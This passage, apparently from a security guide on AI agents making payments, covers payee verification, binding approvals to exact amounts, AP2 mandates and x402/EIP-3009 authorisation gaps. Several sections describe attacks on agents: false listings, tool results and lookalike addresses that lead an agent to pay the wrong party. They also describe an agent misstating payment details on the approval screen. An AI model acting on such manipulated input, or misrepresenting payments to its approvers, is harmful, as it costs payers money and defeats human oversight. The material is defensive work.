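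`pay(supplier="0212", invoice="1047")`

The agent now names a supplier, and ordinary software looks up the confirmed account. Account numbers taken from invoices cannot enter the payment order, whether they were planted by a thief or misread by the agent. The agent could still pick the wrong supplier, but the money would go to an account that Alder had confirmed for one of its suppliers.

### Hard cases

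Suppose Birch really has changed banks. The name check on account 9026 returns a match because the account is in Birch's name. A match is good evidence, but Alder should still phone Birch, because an impostor may have opened an account in Birch's name, or a dishonest employee at Birch may control one that the company does not use. After the call, Alder should mark account 4417 as closed to new payments. Otherwise, an agent that later finds an old invoice might send money to an account that Birch has given up.

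The check is harder to interpret when an intermediary collects the payment, because a correct payment may fail it. If Birch has sold its invoices to Elm Finance, the account will match the name "Elm Finance" but not "Birch Ltd". A thief who owns a company called Elm Finance would get the same results, so the match confirms who will receive the money but not that Birch sold the debt. Alder needs to confirm the sale with Birch, through its known contact, and should record Elm as the payee for Birch's invoices only. Refusing to pay anyone but Birch is also risky, since after a genuine sale Alder may owe the money to Elm.

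Other intermediaries hold one account on behalf of many businesses. Under the EU regulation, the payer can supply extra information identifying the payee, and the provider that holds the account must confirm whether that payee is among its customers. The provider could then confirm Birch as a customer even though the account is in the provider's name. A payment to such an account may also need a reference that directs the money to Birch, so Alder has to confirm both the reference and the IBAN.

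In the third case, a fraudster registers a company with a similar name. Suppose Alder owes Birch GmbH, and the fraudster opens an account for Birch s.r.o., a separate company in another country. If Alder's payment order names Birch GmbH, only the company type differs, and under PKO Bank Polski's rules the check would return a close match, as it does for a missing full stop. If Alder's agent instead copies "Birch s.r.o." from the fraudster's invoice into the order, the check returns a match.

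A company registration number distinguishes the two firms. The EU regulation allows a check against a tax number, a European company identifier or a Legal Entity Identifier (a code unique to one legal entity worldwide). This check works only if the payer's bank offers it and the payee's bank has the identifier on record. Until such checks are common, Alder should compare the registration number on the invoice with its supplier file, and treat a new company with a familiar name as a new supplier.

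### Card merchants and blockchain addresses

When paying by card, Alder has to confirm the shop's identity instead of an account number. A copy of Birch's website with one letter changed in its address can accept cards, and the charge will go through without an error but pay the wrong merchant. The name on the card statement is weak evidence of which shop was paid, because many shops trade under one name and bill under another.

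Alder can instead record the merchant identifier from a purchase that Birch has confirmed, and restrict the agent's card to that merchant if the card issuer allows it. On a marketplace, thousands of sellers may share one merchant identifier, so Alder also has to check that the order names the intended seller.

A blockchain address has no bank that could check the owner's name. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, their survey of agent payments, that in x402 and similar protocols the service's reply to a request contains the recipient's address and the amount. The party asking for money therefore supplies the destination, as the sender of an invoice does.

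Agents often find these services through published descriptions or registries. An attacker can copy a data seller's name, description and prices into a new listing with a different web address, and an agent that follows the listing will get a valid request to pay the attacker. A blockchain registry can show that nobody has altered the listing since it was published, but this doesn't help if the attacker published it. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that add identity checks, and others that rank services by past payments. An attacker could try to inflate its ranking by paying itself from many wallets, although some designs give more weight to payments from reputable agents.

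Lookalike addresses exploit a different habit. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, each with 16 possible values, and wallet software often shows only the ends, such as 0x4a7c…91e3. An attacker can generate addresses until one has the same first four and last four characters, which takes on average:

`16^8 = 4,294,967,296 attempts`

At 100 million attempts a second, an attacker can generate an address resembling Birch's in about 43 seconds. The attacker then sends Alder's wallet a tiny payment from the new address, so that this address appears in the payment history next to the real one. An agent told to "pay Birch at the same address as last time" could copy the wrong entry. Matching all 40 characters would take more than 10^48 attempts, so software that compares the full address defeats the attack.

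An allowlist lets the payer compare the destination address with addresses it has already approved. Each entry should contain the full address, the blockchain and the token, and Alder must get the address through a known contact, never from the payment history. Alder can test a new entry by sending a small, unusual sum, such as 1.37 USDC, and calling Birch to ask how much arrived. Some sellers create a new address for every order, so a fixed list can't cover them. Alder can ask these sellers to sign each address digitally, then check the signature against a key the seller confirmed in advance.

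## Binding an approval to one payee and one amount

A manager at Alder approves a payment of EUR 4,860.00 to Birch's confirmed account, 4417, at ten, and the payment order goes out at noon. In between, the agent may reread the invoice and rebuild the order with account 9026. The approval should then no longer count, but it still will if Alder's software recorded only that somebody approved invoice 1047.

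Binding ties an approval to exact transaction details, so that it is invalid for any others. Many approvals are much broader.

| What the manager approves | Payments the approval lets through |
|---|---|
| The agent's session with the bank | Any sum to anyone until the session ends |
| The payment tool | Any sum to anyone until someone withdraws the permission |
| A budget of EUR 25,000 a month | Any payee until the total reaches EUR 25,000 |
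| Payments to Birch of up to EUR 5,000 | Any such payment to Birch, owed or not |
| EUR 4,860.00 to account 4417 for invoice 1047 | That payment only |

A broad approval is sometimes the right one. An agent that buys data for a tenth of a cent per request would be useless if a person had to approve each purchase, and a small budget limits the loss well enough. The payer of a supplier invoice knows the payee and the amount in advance, so it gives up little by binding the approval to both.

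### Dynamic linking in EU law

EU law requires a form of binding called dynamic linking. The rule is Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), and it covers remote electronic payments, such as a transfer through a bank's website. The payer first proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. A passcode and a phone would do. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Article 5 adds four conditions:

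1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

A code for a payment of EUR 4,860.00 to Birch therefore cannot be used to pay Birch EUR 48,600.00 or to pay anyone else. The bank must also protect the payment details on the payer's screen from tampering.

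The rule does not prescribe a technology. Some authentication devices have only number keys, so a payer cannot type in the letters of an IBAN. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), allows the code to cover part of the account number or none of it, as long as the four conditions hold. A bank that leaves out the account number needs another way to void the code when the payee changes. The EBA also does not require the payer's own device to compute the code.

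A payer who approves several payments together gets weaker protection, because the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to each payee's share. Suppose Alder approves EUR 4,860.00 for Birch and EUR 1,140.00 for Cedar, a total of EUR 6,000.00. If the agent swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that covers only these is still valid. Alder can prevent this by binding its own approval to each payee and amount in the batch.

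Banks may also skip the authentication and its code in several cases, including payments to a payee on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries, later payments in a series with the same payee and amount, and remote payments of up to EUR 30, within limits on their number or total amount. Another exemption covers dedicated corporate payment systems that the authorities consider equally secure. A firm that pays through such a system may never see a code, so it shouldn't count on the bank to bind its approvals to a payee and amount.

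The 2018 regulation still applies, but the EU is replacing the law it was made under. The final compromise text of the Payment Services Regulation, published by the Council of the EU, still links approval to a specific amount and payee. It requires the EBA to draft new technical standards within a year of the law's entry into force. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament's second reading was still to come as of 2 November, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Even if the EU published it in January 2027, the first parts would not apply until July 2028.

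The first condition is the difficult one for agents. The law firm Ashurst believes the authentication rules apply when an AI agent initiates a payment for a payer. If Alder gave its agent the passcode and access to the phone, the agent could complete the procedure without anyone at Alder seeing the amount or the payee. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, expects new rules on consent for agent payments.

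Payments that the seller initiates may avoid this difficulty. Under the compromise text, they need no authentication if the payer is not involved at the time. Instead, the payer authenticates when setting up the mandate, if that happens remotely and a payment provider takes part. But the payer may not yet know the exact amount then, so such a mandate works more like a budget than an approval bound to one amount.

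### Building a bound approval

Alder can bind its own approvals regardless of what its bank does. It first chooses which details to fix, and any detail it leaves out can change without voiding the approval. If Alder left out the currency, an approval for 4,860.00 would cover a payment in pounds as well as one in euros. For an invoice, Alder could reasonably fix the account, payee, amount, currency, invoice number and payment date.

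Software outside the agent then writes these details in a canonical form, which means that the same payment always produces exactly the same text. Two programs might otherwise put the fields in a different order or add a space, and a hash function would treat the results as different data. A published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and fixes how numbers look. Invoice 1047 becomes one line of text, shown here on three:

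```
{"account":"DE78900100200012344417","amount":486000,
"currency":"EUR","date":"2026-11-30","invoice":"1047",
"payee":"Birch Ltd"}
```

The amount is in cents. The standard does not correct the values themselves, so "Birch Ltd" and "Birch Ltd." still produce different texts. Alder should take the name from its supplier file every time, or bind a supplier number instead of the name.

Next, a hash function turns the text into a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, and the chance that a changed payment happens to have the same digest is about one in 10^77. The manager then signs the digest with a key that the agent cannot use, for example one stored on the manager's phone. The signature also covers an expiry time and a nonce, a value that is used only once:

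```
digest   = SHA-256(canonical(payment details))
approval = sign(digest, nonce, expiry)

just before sending:
    order = the payment order that will go to the bank
    if SHA-256(canonical(order)) is not digest:      STOP
    if the signature is invalid or has expired:      STOP
    if the nonce has already been used:              STOP
    record the nonce as used and SEND
```

Keeping the nonce out of the digest lets two managers sign with different nonces while their digests still match, as a quorum requires.

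| Order just before sending | Result |
|---|---|
| EUR 4,860.00 to account 4417 on 30 November | Digest matches; sent |
| EUR 48,600.00 to account 4417 | Amount is now 4860000; stopped |
| EUR 4,860.00 to account 9026 | Account differs; stopped |
| EUR 4,860.00 to account 4417, payee "Birch Ltd." | Name differs by a full stop; stopped needlessly |
| The approved order a second time | Nonce already used; stopped |

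Before payment, the software has to either compute the digest from the order it is about to send, or discard the agent's version and send the saved one. If it computes the digest from its saved copy of the approved details but sends an order the agent has rebuilt, the digests will match even if the agent has changed the payee or amount. Sending the saved order is simpler because the agent then can't change anything after the approval. Some payment rails would also refuse a changed order, but others would not.

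A firm with one payment program could skip the digest, store the approved details and compare them with the payment field by field. Digests become useful when an approval is sent between systems, or when a phone has to sign it.

### What the approver sees

The binding preserves whatever the manager signed, including an account number that the approval screen left out. An agent that writes the text on that screen can omit or misstate any detail, and every later check will still pass.

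The software that computes the digest should therefore also produce the display from the same data. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026), simulated and AI approvers caught far more altered actions when they saw a display built from the bound data than when they saw the agent's own description.

Two different payments should also never look the same on the screen. If the display shortens every account number to its last four digits, it would show 4417 for Birch and for any other account with that ending. Long names could also push the amount off a small screen. Showing what is new, for instance "Alder has never paid this account", helps because the approver may not remember earlier account numbers.

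The agent's explanation can still be useful, for example for understanding why the invoice is urgent or which delivery it covers. The explanation belongs in a separate box below the payee and the amount, labelled as the agent's text.

### Which amount to bind

An amount can change between approval and payment for good reasons, and even a correct figure is ambiguous without its currency. In minor units, 486000 means 4,860.00 in euros, 486,000 in yen and 486.000 in Kuwaiti dinars, because these currencies have two, zero and three decimal places respectively. The approval therefore has to bind the currency too. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online checkouts, the merchant determines the currency, partly from the buyer's location, so an agent could approve one currency and be billed in another.

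Stablecoins use more decimal places than dollars do. USDC has six, so 4,860 USDC is 4,860,000,000 units, and software that read this figure as cents would treat it as $48.6 million. Some tokens have 18 decimal places, so one token is 10^18 units. Many programs that read JSON can't store every whole number above about 9 × 10^15 exactly, so such amounts should be written as text.

Tax and fees belong in the bound total. In an example from UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, two widgets at $25.00 cost $50.00, and $4.00 of tax brings the total to $54.00. An approval for $50.00 would block the purchase or, if the software ignored tax, fail to fix the final charge. Fees and a tip made up more than half of what Geoffrey Fowler paid for the eggs an AI agent bought him.

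Tips and hotel bills are harder to bind to one amount because nobody knows the total in advance. Under EU law, when a payer agrees to have an exact sum blocked on a card, the authentication code is specific to that sum. The payer can treat it as a ceiling. If Alder approves a hold of EUR 200 for a hotel room, the approval covers a final bill of EUR 180, but a bill of EUR 215 needs a new approval.

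With foreign currency, either the amount sent or the amount received can be exact, but usually not both. Suppose Alder owes a US supplier $5,000.00. At $1.10 to the euro, this costs EUR 4,545.45. Alder can bind the approval to the $5,000.00 it owes and cap its own cost at EUR 4,600.00. If the euro falls below about $1.087, the payment stops and a person decides whether to pay more.

A tolerance on the amount avoids pointless refusals, but its cost grows with the number of payments. For a firm that pays 5,000 invoices a month, averaging EUR 1,000 each, a tolerance of one cent could cost up to EUR 50 a month, and a tolerance of 2% up to EUR 100,000, without breaching any approval. Account numbers need no tolerance. The approval should also state whether its amount is exact or a ceiling.

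### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

When one firm builds and sends the payment order, it is enough to bind the approval within that firm. In an online purchase, the merchant sets the price and other companies supply the card details and process the payment, so all of them need to know what the buyer approved. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026), a security analysis of the protocol.

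AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

| Role | Work | Duty before the purchase can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the order and carries out the purchase | Obtain signed mandates |
| Trusted surface | Shows the mandates to the user | Obtain informed consent |
| Merchant | Sets the terms and supplies the goods | Compare the checkout mandate with the order it signed |
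| Credential provider | Supplies the card or other means of payment | Verify the payment mandate |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | Verify that the payment credential fits this order |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may use one to communicate, but must run their checks in deterministic code. One company may play several roles. It then has the duties of each, but its checks are no longer independent of one another.

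A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. AP2 has two kinds: a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Each can be open or closed.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open form | Sets limits on what the agent may buy | Sets limits on what the agent may pay |
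| Closed form | Names one order | Names one amount for that order |
| Who verifies it | Merchant | Credential provider, processor and any card network |

When the user is present, the agent collects the two widgets, and the merchant signs a $54.00 order, which AP2 calls the checkout. The agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves both. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment credential. The agent then gives this credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed and starts the payment through its processor. If the payment method pushes money to the merchant, as a bank transfer does, the merchant waits for confirmation that the funds have arrived.

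Both closed mandates contain the same digest of the merchant's signed checkout, in the checkout mandate's `checkout_hash` field and the payment mandate's `transaction_id` field. If an agent attached the payment mandate for the $54.00 order to an order for $540.00, the digests would differ and verification would fail. Under UCP, the merchant also compares the order's number, items and totals with its current records, so it can reject a mandate for a basket that has since changed.

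A digest can reveal an order if somebody can guess the contents. A shop with 10,000 products has about 50 million possible pairs, and a computer could hash every pair in about a second to see which one matches. AP2 prevents this by requiring the merchant to use a signature with a random element, so nobody can reproduce the signed order by guessing. UCP gives every checkout a unique number, which has the same effect. It also notes that AP2's documents are inconsistent about whether the random signature is still necessary.

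A user who will be away approves limits before the agent finds an order. For example, they might approve open mandates that allow two widgets for up to $60.00 from three named shops. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds the $54.00 order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents both sets. The merchant and the payment companies check the order against the limits relevant to them.

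In this mode, a person approves only the limits, much like the grants described earlier. The closed mandate binds the payment to one order, but no person has approved paying $54.00 to a particular shop. It is doubtful that this satisfies the EU rule, since the payer does not see the final amount or payee.

How well the limits work also depends on who checks them. The merchant checks the limits in the checkout mandate, but it profits from the sale. A cautious user would therefore put a price ceiling and a list of permitted shops in the payment mandate, where the credential provider can check them.

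At the end, the merchant returns a checkout receipt and the processor returns a payment receipt. Each receipt refers to its closed mandate by digest and records acceptance or an error, which helps anyone who later compares the purchase with the approval. An agent must not present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several orders under one mandate.

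### Whether a valid signature proves intent

The specification describes verified mandates as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". They do not prove that the user wanted the payment, because a person can see and approve an order without getting what they wanted.

Even what the user saw may be uncertain. UCP allows two ways of signing. In one, the user's own wallet signs with a key linked to a credential from a bank or card network. In the other, a trusted platform signs with its own key after the user consents, and the merchant relies on the platform to have obtained that consent. The platform's signature proves only that the platform approved the purchase, so showing that the user approved it would require the platform's records.

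Aviv and colleagues examined what can go wrong even if the cryptography works. They assumed that nobody can forge a signature, that every company follows AP2's rules for signing and message formats, and that the trusted surface contains no language model. Under these assumptions, nobody can change a signed order without being noticed or move a payment mandate to another order.

The signatures do not cover the material that led to the order. Before anyone signs, the agent reads product listings, receives results from its tools and exchanges messages with the merchant's agent. If any of this is false, the agent may choose the wrong product, accept a hidden charge or draft limits that permit the wrong shop. The mandates then record the mistake accurately, and every signature is valid. The same can happen without manipulation. In Wagman's example of flights booked for the wrong weekend, AP2 mandates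 could have been valid.

The analysis lists 48 threats in five families and rates eight of them high in at least one kind of system. The rating averages two scores out of ten, one for conventional severity and one for how far the threat involves features of agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability. It then multiplies the average by 0.97, because the evidence comes from demonstrations rather than attacks on working systems. For manipulation of the material an agent reads before signing, this gives:

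`(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2`

High ratings start at 7.0. Reuse of a mandate by a single agent has a conventional severity of 8.9 but an agent score of 4.0, so its combined rating is 6.3, which counts as medium. The averaging therefore partly determines which threats rate high, and a firm that addressed only the eight high-rated threats could leave a serious conventional weakness in place. The ratings assume no protective measures and do not measure how often the threats occur. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on it. This shows that the threats are possible in practice, but not how often they occur in real purchases.

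The risk depends on how a company sets up the system. If the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent use the same tool server for prices and stock, both will receive any false price it supplies, and comparing their figures won't reveal the error. On a marketplace, the user may approve a purchase from the marketplace while a seller they never see sets the price and ships the goods.

As safeguards, Aviv and colleagues set out eight security requirements. Several repeat AP2's own rules, such as tying both mandates to one checkout, enforcing the limits in open mandates and having each company do its checks independently. Others concern matters that AP2 leaves largely to the companies using it:

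- The trusted surface must show the mandates faithfully and record the user's actual decision.
- Signing keys must stay secret, and the records that identify agents and their addresses must stay authentic.
- Companies must reject expired or reused closed mandates.
- They must keep the mandates, orders and receipts intact for later disputes.

They also built mitigations for the eight high-rated threats and a scanner that detects how a system is set up and selects suitable tests. The tests check the configuration, whether the roles are consistent with one another, and how the system responds to simulated attacks. So far, they have evaluated the scanner only on the system they built.

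These requirements make it more likely that the signed limits are the ones the user approved and that every company enforces them. The limits may still not express what the user wanted, a problem Aviv and colleagues explicitly leave open. A family that wants to travel on the second weekend of May can state the dates as a limit, and software can reject flights on other dates. A wish for "a quiet hotel" is much harder to turn into a rule, so it is better for a person to check the final order.

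Businesses are in a stronger position because they often write down what they want before the agent starts. Alder can compare the merchant's signed order with its own purchase order before anyone approves it. The merchant cannot make this comparison because it does not have Alder's internal records. If the purchase order lists 100 lamps at EUR 30.00 and the merchant's order lists them at EUR 36.00, ordinary software will detect the extra EUR 600.00, however convincing the listing was. But if the listing falsely describes the lamps as waterproof, the two orders will still match, and Alder will discover the problem only after it starts using the lamps.

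## What the payment system itself enforces

Before Alder sends a payment, its software can check every detail against the manager's approval. After that, the payment rail acts on the instruction it receives, which may contain only some of those details. If the manager approved a payee, an amount, an order and a deadline, Alder needs to know which of the four the rail enforces.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the authority gap as everything that a signed instruction permits but the mandate does not. The mandate is the payer's statement of one approved payment. Suppose Alder approves a single payment of 10 USDC to a data seller but signs an allowance that lets the seller withdraw up to 10 USDC. The seller can then take 5 USDC twice, which stays within the limit but falls in the gap because Alder approved only one payment. An instruction has no gap if nobody who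 holds it can cause a payment that the mandate forbids.

### Bank transfers

A bank transfer instruction names one account and one exact amount, and the bank carries it out as written. The bank usually doesn't see the mandate, so it passes on "1047" as a reference without checking that Birch issued an invoice with that number. Where it applies, dynamic linking covers the payee and the amount, but not the order or the deadline. Much more goes unchecked if the agent has Alder's login.

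### Restricted card tokens

A card token is a substitute for a card number and is unrelated to blockchain tokens. The company that issues the token can restrict it to a merchant, an amount and a time period, and decline any charge outside those limits.

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes one example, a shared payment token that the agent creates for one seller, caps at the order's total, and can revoke at any time. The sample token in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* allows a charge of up to $10.00 and expires after 24 hours. The expiry is optional, and so is an identifier that can link the token to a particular cart. Without that link, the seller could charge the order's total for different goods.

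Because the agent sets the limits, they protect the payer more from the seller than from the agent's own mistakes. If a false listing leads the agent to a lookalike shop, the agent can issue a token for that shop, and Stripe will enforce the wrong restriction. Alder's policy engine should therefore create the token from the approved order.

With Intelligent Commerce, Visa's service for agents, the user first authenticates an instruction, and the agent requests a card credential for a specific amount and merchant. Visa compares that request with the instruction, and later compares the merchant's charge with the request. If the agent requested $54.00 and the merchant tried to charge $540.00, the later comparison would reveal the difference. Visa also checks the agent's signature when the agent retrieves the credential.

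A limit on the merchant is weaker than a limit on the amount until the payment system can reliably match the merchant on a charge to the merchant in the credential request. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires that request to contain the total, the currency, and the merchant's name and web address, but the charge arrives through the merchant's bank with a different identifier for the merchant. Visa acknowledges that the service needs a mechanism to link the two.

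The networks also record what the user wanted, but they can't enforce all of it. The purchase instructions in Bank of America's developer documentation require a decline threshold, an end time and a description. A network can compare a charge with the threshold and the end time, but a card charge normally contains no list of goods to compare with the description. Mastercard offers tokens with controls on each transaction, and cart data that merchants can use as an audit trail in disputes. That data may help Alder get its money back after a wrong purchase, but it doesn't block the purchase.

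### How an x402 payment works

x402 takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside and hardly anyone used. An agent that buys share prices through x402 goes through these steps:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment authorisation, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
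4. The server asks a facilitator to verify the authorisation.
5. The server prepares the data, asks the facilitator to settle the payment, and returns the data.

A facilitator is a company that checks signed authorisations and submits them to the blockchain, so that neither buyer nor seller has to pay the network fee. It does not hold the money, as Cloudflare explains.

Coinbase created x402 and handed it to a new foundation that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. The protocol supports both cards and stablecoins. According to Circle, it standardises only the negotiation, while the payment method determines how the money moves. The limits the payment system enforces therefore depend on what the wallet signs in the third step.

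### EIP-3009, field by field

For fixed prices on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, x402 normally uses EIP-3009, a standard for authorising a single transfer with a signature (x402's *Exact*). USDC supports EIP-3009. The signed message has six fields, shown here with example values from x402's *Exact Scheme*.

| Field | Example | What the token contract enforces |
|---|---|---|
| `from` | 0x857b…6b66 | The signature must come from this payer's key |
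| `to` | 0x2096…287C | The money can go only to this address |
| `value` | 10000 | The transfer is for exactly 0.01 USDC |
| `validAfter` | 1740672089 | The transfer must happen after this second |
| `validBefore` | 1740672154 | The transfer must happen before this second |
| `nonce` | 0xf374…3480 | The payer can use this value only once |

The times count seconds since the start of 1970, and both limits exclude the second they name, so this payment has a 64-second window in which it can settle. The signature normally also covers the token contract's address and the blockchain's ID number, so nobody can reuse it for another token or on another chain.

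The token contract is the program that records who owns each token. In the sample code in Kim, Britz and Knott (2020), in *ERC-3009*, another name for the same standard, it does the following:

```
if now <= validAfter or now >= validBefore:   REJECT
if the payer has already used this nonce:     REJECT
if the signature does not match all fields:   REJECT
mark the nonce as used
move value from the payer to the payee
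```

The code does not check who submits the authorisation, so anyone who obtains a copy can submit it. The authorisation also has no field for the order. The standard includes a second version, called receive, in which the contract accepts the authorisation only from the payee. Kim and colleagues recommend this version when another program collects the payment, because an outsider could otherwise submit the transfer first without that program detecting it.

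The four limits in the manager's approval fare differently on each rail:

| Approved limit | Bank transfer | Restricted card token | EIP-3009 transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Account number | Merchant, if the identifiers match | Exact address |
| Amount | Exact | Usually a maximum | Exact |
| Order | Reference that the bank does not check | Optional link to a cart | No field |
| Deadline | Payment date at most | Expiry, if somebody sets one | Exact to the second |

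### Twelve ways to authorise a stablecoin payment

EIP-3009 is one of several ways to pay with a stablecoin, and some of the others leave far wider gaps. You and colleagues, who work at the University of Notre Dame, compared 12 of them against nine kinds of violation:

- **Payee:** the money reaches somebody else.
- **Size:** one transfer exceeds the approved amount.
- **Total:** the transfers together exceed it.
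- **Deadline:** a transfer happens too late.
- **Submitter:** somebody other than the designated party triggers the payment.
- **Order:** the merchant accepts the payment for a different order at the same price.
- **Chain:** a transfer happens on another blockchain.
- **Leftover authority:** further transfers remain possible after the approved one.
- **Revocation:** a transfer happens after the payer has revoked the permission.

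The table shows the main results. A permit is a signed message that creates an allowance, and Permit2 is a shared contract that can move a payer's tokens once the payer has given it a standing approval.

| What the payer signs | Violations that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Unlimited allowance | Payee, size, total, deadline, order, leftover authority |
| Allowance or permit for the exact amount | Payee, deadline, order |
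| Plain Permit2 transfer | Payee, order |
| EIP-3009 transfer, as x402 uses it | Submitter, order |
| EIP-3009 receive | Order |
| EIP-3009 transfer with an order digest | Submitter |
| EIP-3009 receive with an order digest | None, if the merchant submits the payment itself |

Revocation works in every row only if it reaches the blockchain before the payment does.

You and colleagues derived these results from the specifications, then attacked local copies of the contract code used on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. They ran 300 randomly generated payments for each of 106 combinations of payment method and violation, for a total of 31,800 trials. Every trial matched the derivation. All 300 trials of each combination gave the same outcome, so the evidence is closer to 106 checks than to 31,800. A failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail, so the paper relies on the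 derivation for that claim.

The method that leaves the submitter open is also the most common. You et al. sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations used on Base between May and November 2026 and found that any holder of the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them. Registered x402 facilitators submitted nearly all of those the researchers could decode.

This measures exposure, and the sample contains no evidence of abuse. A stranger who copies such an authorisation can't redirect the money or change the amount, but can submit it before the facilitator does. The merchant then sees a failed settlement for a request that the buyer has paid for. A dishonest facilitator could also hold the payment back. The median authorisation had 296 seconds left when it was used, but 0.6% had more than 30 days. The median payment was about half a cent, so little is usually at stake. But if Alder paid Birch 4,860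 USDC with a 30-day authorisation, someone could delay the payment for most of a month.

### Binding the order, and what it hides

EIP-3009 has no field for the order, but the payer can put it in the nonce. The contract checks only that the nonce is new, and the nonce is 32 bytes long, the same length as a digest from Keccak-256, the hash function that Ethereum uses. The wallet can therefore replace the usual random number with a digest of the approved terms:

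```
nonce = Keccak-256(chain, token, payer, merchant, amount,
                   start, deadline, submitter, order, cart)
```

The signature covers the nonce, which is a digest of the order, so it covers the order too. The merchant computes the digest from its own quote and rejects the payment if it doesn't match the nonce.

Suppose a seller offers two data files for 54 USDC each, as orders 71 and 72. With random nonces, a seller that checks only the payee and amount could accept the payment for order 71 as payment for order 72. With a digest instead of a random nonce, the payment matches only order 71. In the trials, this change reduced successful order substitutions from 300 out of 300 to zero. The ambiguity is common in practice. In 20-second slices of the sample studied by You and colleagues, 40.1% of authorisations had the same payer, payee and amount as another authorisation with an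 overlapping validity period. A seller can also distinguish such authorisations by recording which nonce came with which request.

Even then, the token contract does not check the order. It would transfer the 54 USDC for either file, so the protection depends on the merchant recomputing the digest. A dishonest merchant can still take the money and deliver nothing.

Restricting who can submit the payment is harder. The receive version accepts an authorisation only from the payee, but x402 merchants usually leave submission to a facilitator. An ordinary blockchain account cannot run code, so the merchant's account can't make the required call inside the facilitator's transaction. A separate contract solves this by receiving the money and forwarding it to the merchant in one indivisible step. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol does this, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample. MandateLock,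 a simpler version built by You and colleagues, checks the submitter, the time and the terms before it forwards the exact amount. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests.

But the forwarding contract is the formal recipient, so its address goes in the `to` field. When You and colleagues tried this in MetaMask, a popular wallet, the blockchain enforced more of the mandate, but the person signing could see less of it. The approval screen showed the contract's address instead of the merchant's, and changing the order changed only the nonce, a long string of characters that no person can interpret.

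A wallet can fix this by taking the full mandate with the request, recomputing the nonce, and showing the payer the corresponding merchant and order. The payer then has to trust the wallet to do this correctly. A merchant that operates its own receiving contract avoids the problem, because its address stays in the `to` field.

MandateLock's stronger binding raises the cost of settlement from $0.00072 for a plain x402 transfer to $0.00090. That is an increase from 13% to 16% of the median payment in the sample, but the difference would be negligible on a supplier invoice.

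### When every displayed field is right

A wallet cannot fully protect the payer just by comparing the fields of each request with the mandate. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, a companion paper by You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which a person tells an agent to pay a coffee shop up to $25 in USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that names the shop, 25 USDC and Friday. All the details match, but Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. The allowance it creates never expires, so the shop, or a thief with the shop's key, can send the 25 USDC to any address months later.

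The researchers generated 2,130 requests of 13 types and ran 62,979 sequences of actions to find out what a holder of each signature could do. In 1,680 cases, at least one sequence broke the mandate. They then tried the checks that wallets and payment services use:

- A check of the displayed fields and expiry, combined with a list of permitted addresses, let through 265 of the 1,680.
- Simulating the intended payment let through 840, because a simulation follows one use of the signature and misses the others.
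- x402's own verification applied to 780 of the harmful requests. It let through 120 when the payment requirements came from the mandate, and 690 when the merchant wrote them.

The last result matters most for x402 users. A facilitator checks the authorisation against the seller's requirements, so its approval assures the seller of payment, but the buyer learns very little from it.

Of the 265 requests, 90 were permits or similar objects that let the spender choose the recipient, which no field values can make safe. The other 175 had smaller faults. Some became valid before the mandate started, and others exceeded the cap only when added together, such as two authorisations for one purchase after a retry.

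The researchers derive a rule from this for any signature an agent may handle. The signed message, or contract code the payer trusts, must name the recipient, cap the total, and end the power to pay by the deadline. Their checker, Closure, works out everything a signature would permit and refuses to sign if any of it falls outside the mandate. It rejected all 1,680 harmful requests and accepted the other 450, typically within 12 millionths of a second.

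The same people wrote Closure's checker and most of the attacks it was tested against, which makes its perfect score less convincing. An independent attack generator found no violation among the requests in its sample that Closure had accepted, but the requests were artificial, and nobody knows how often real agents produce faulty ones. Closure also tests a looser mandate than *Signed but Unbound* does, one that specifies neither an order nor a designated submitter. An ordinary x402 authorisation can therefore pass Closure without being bound to either.

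### The rail or the payer's own gateway

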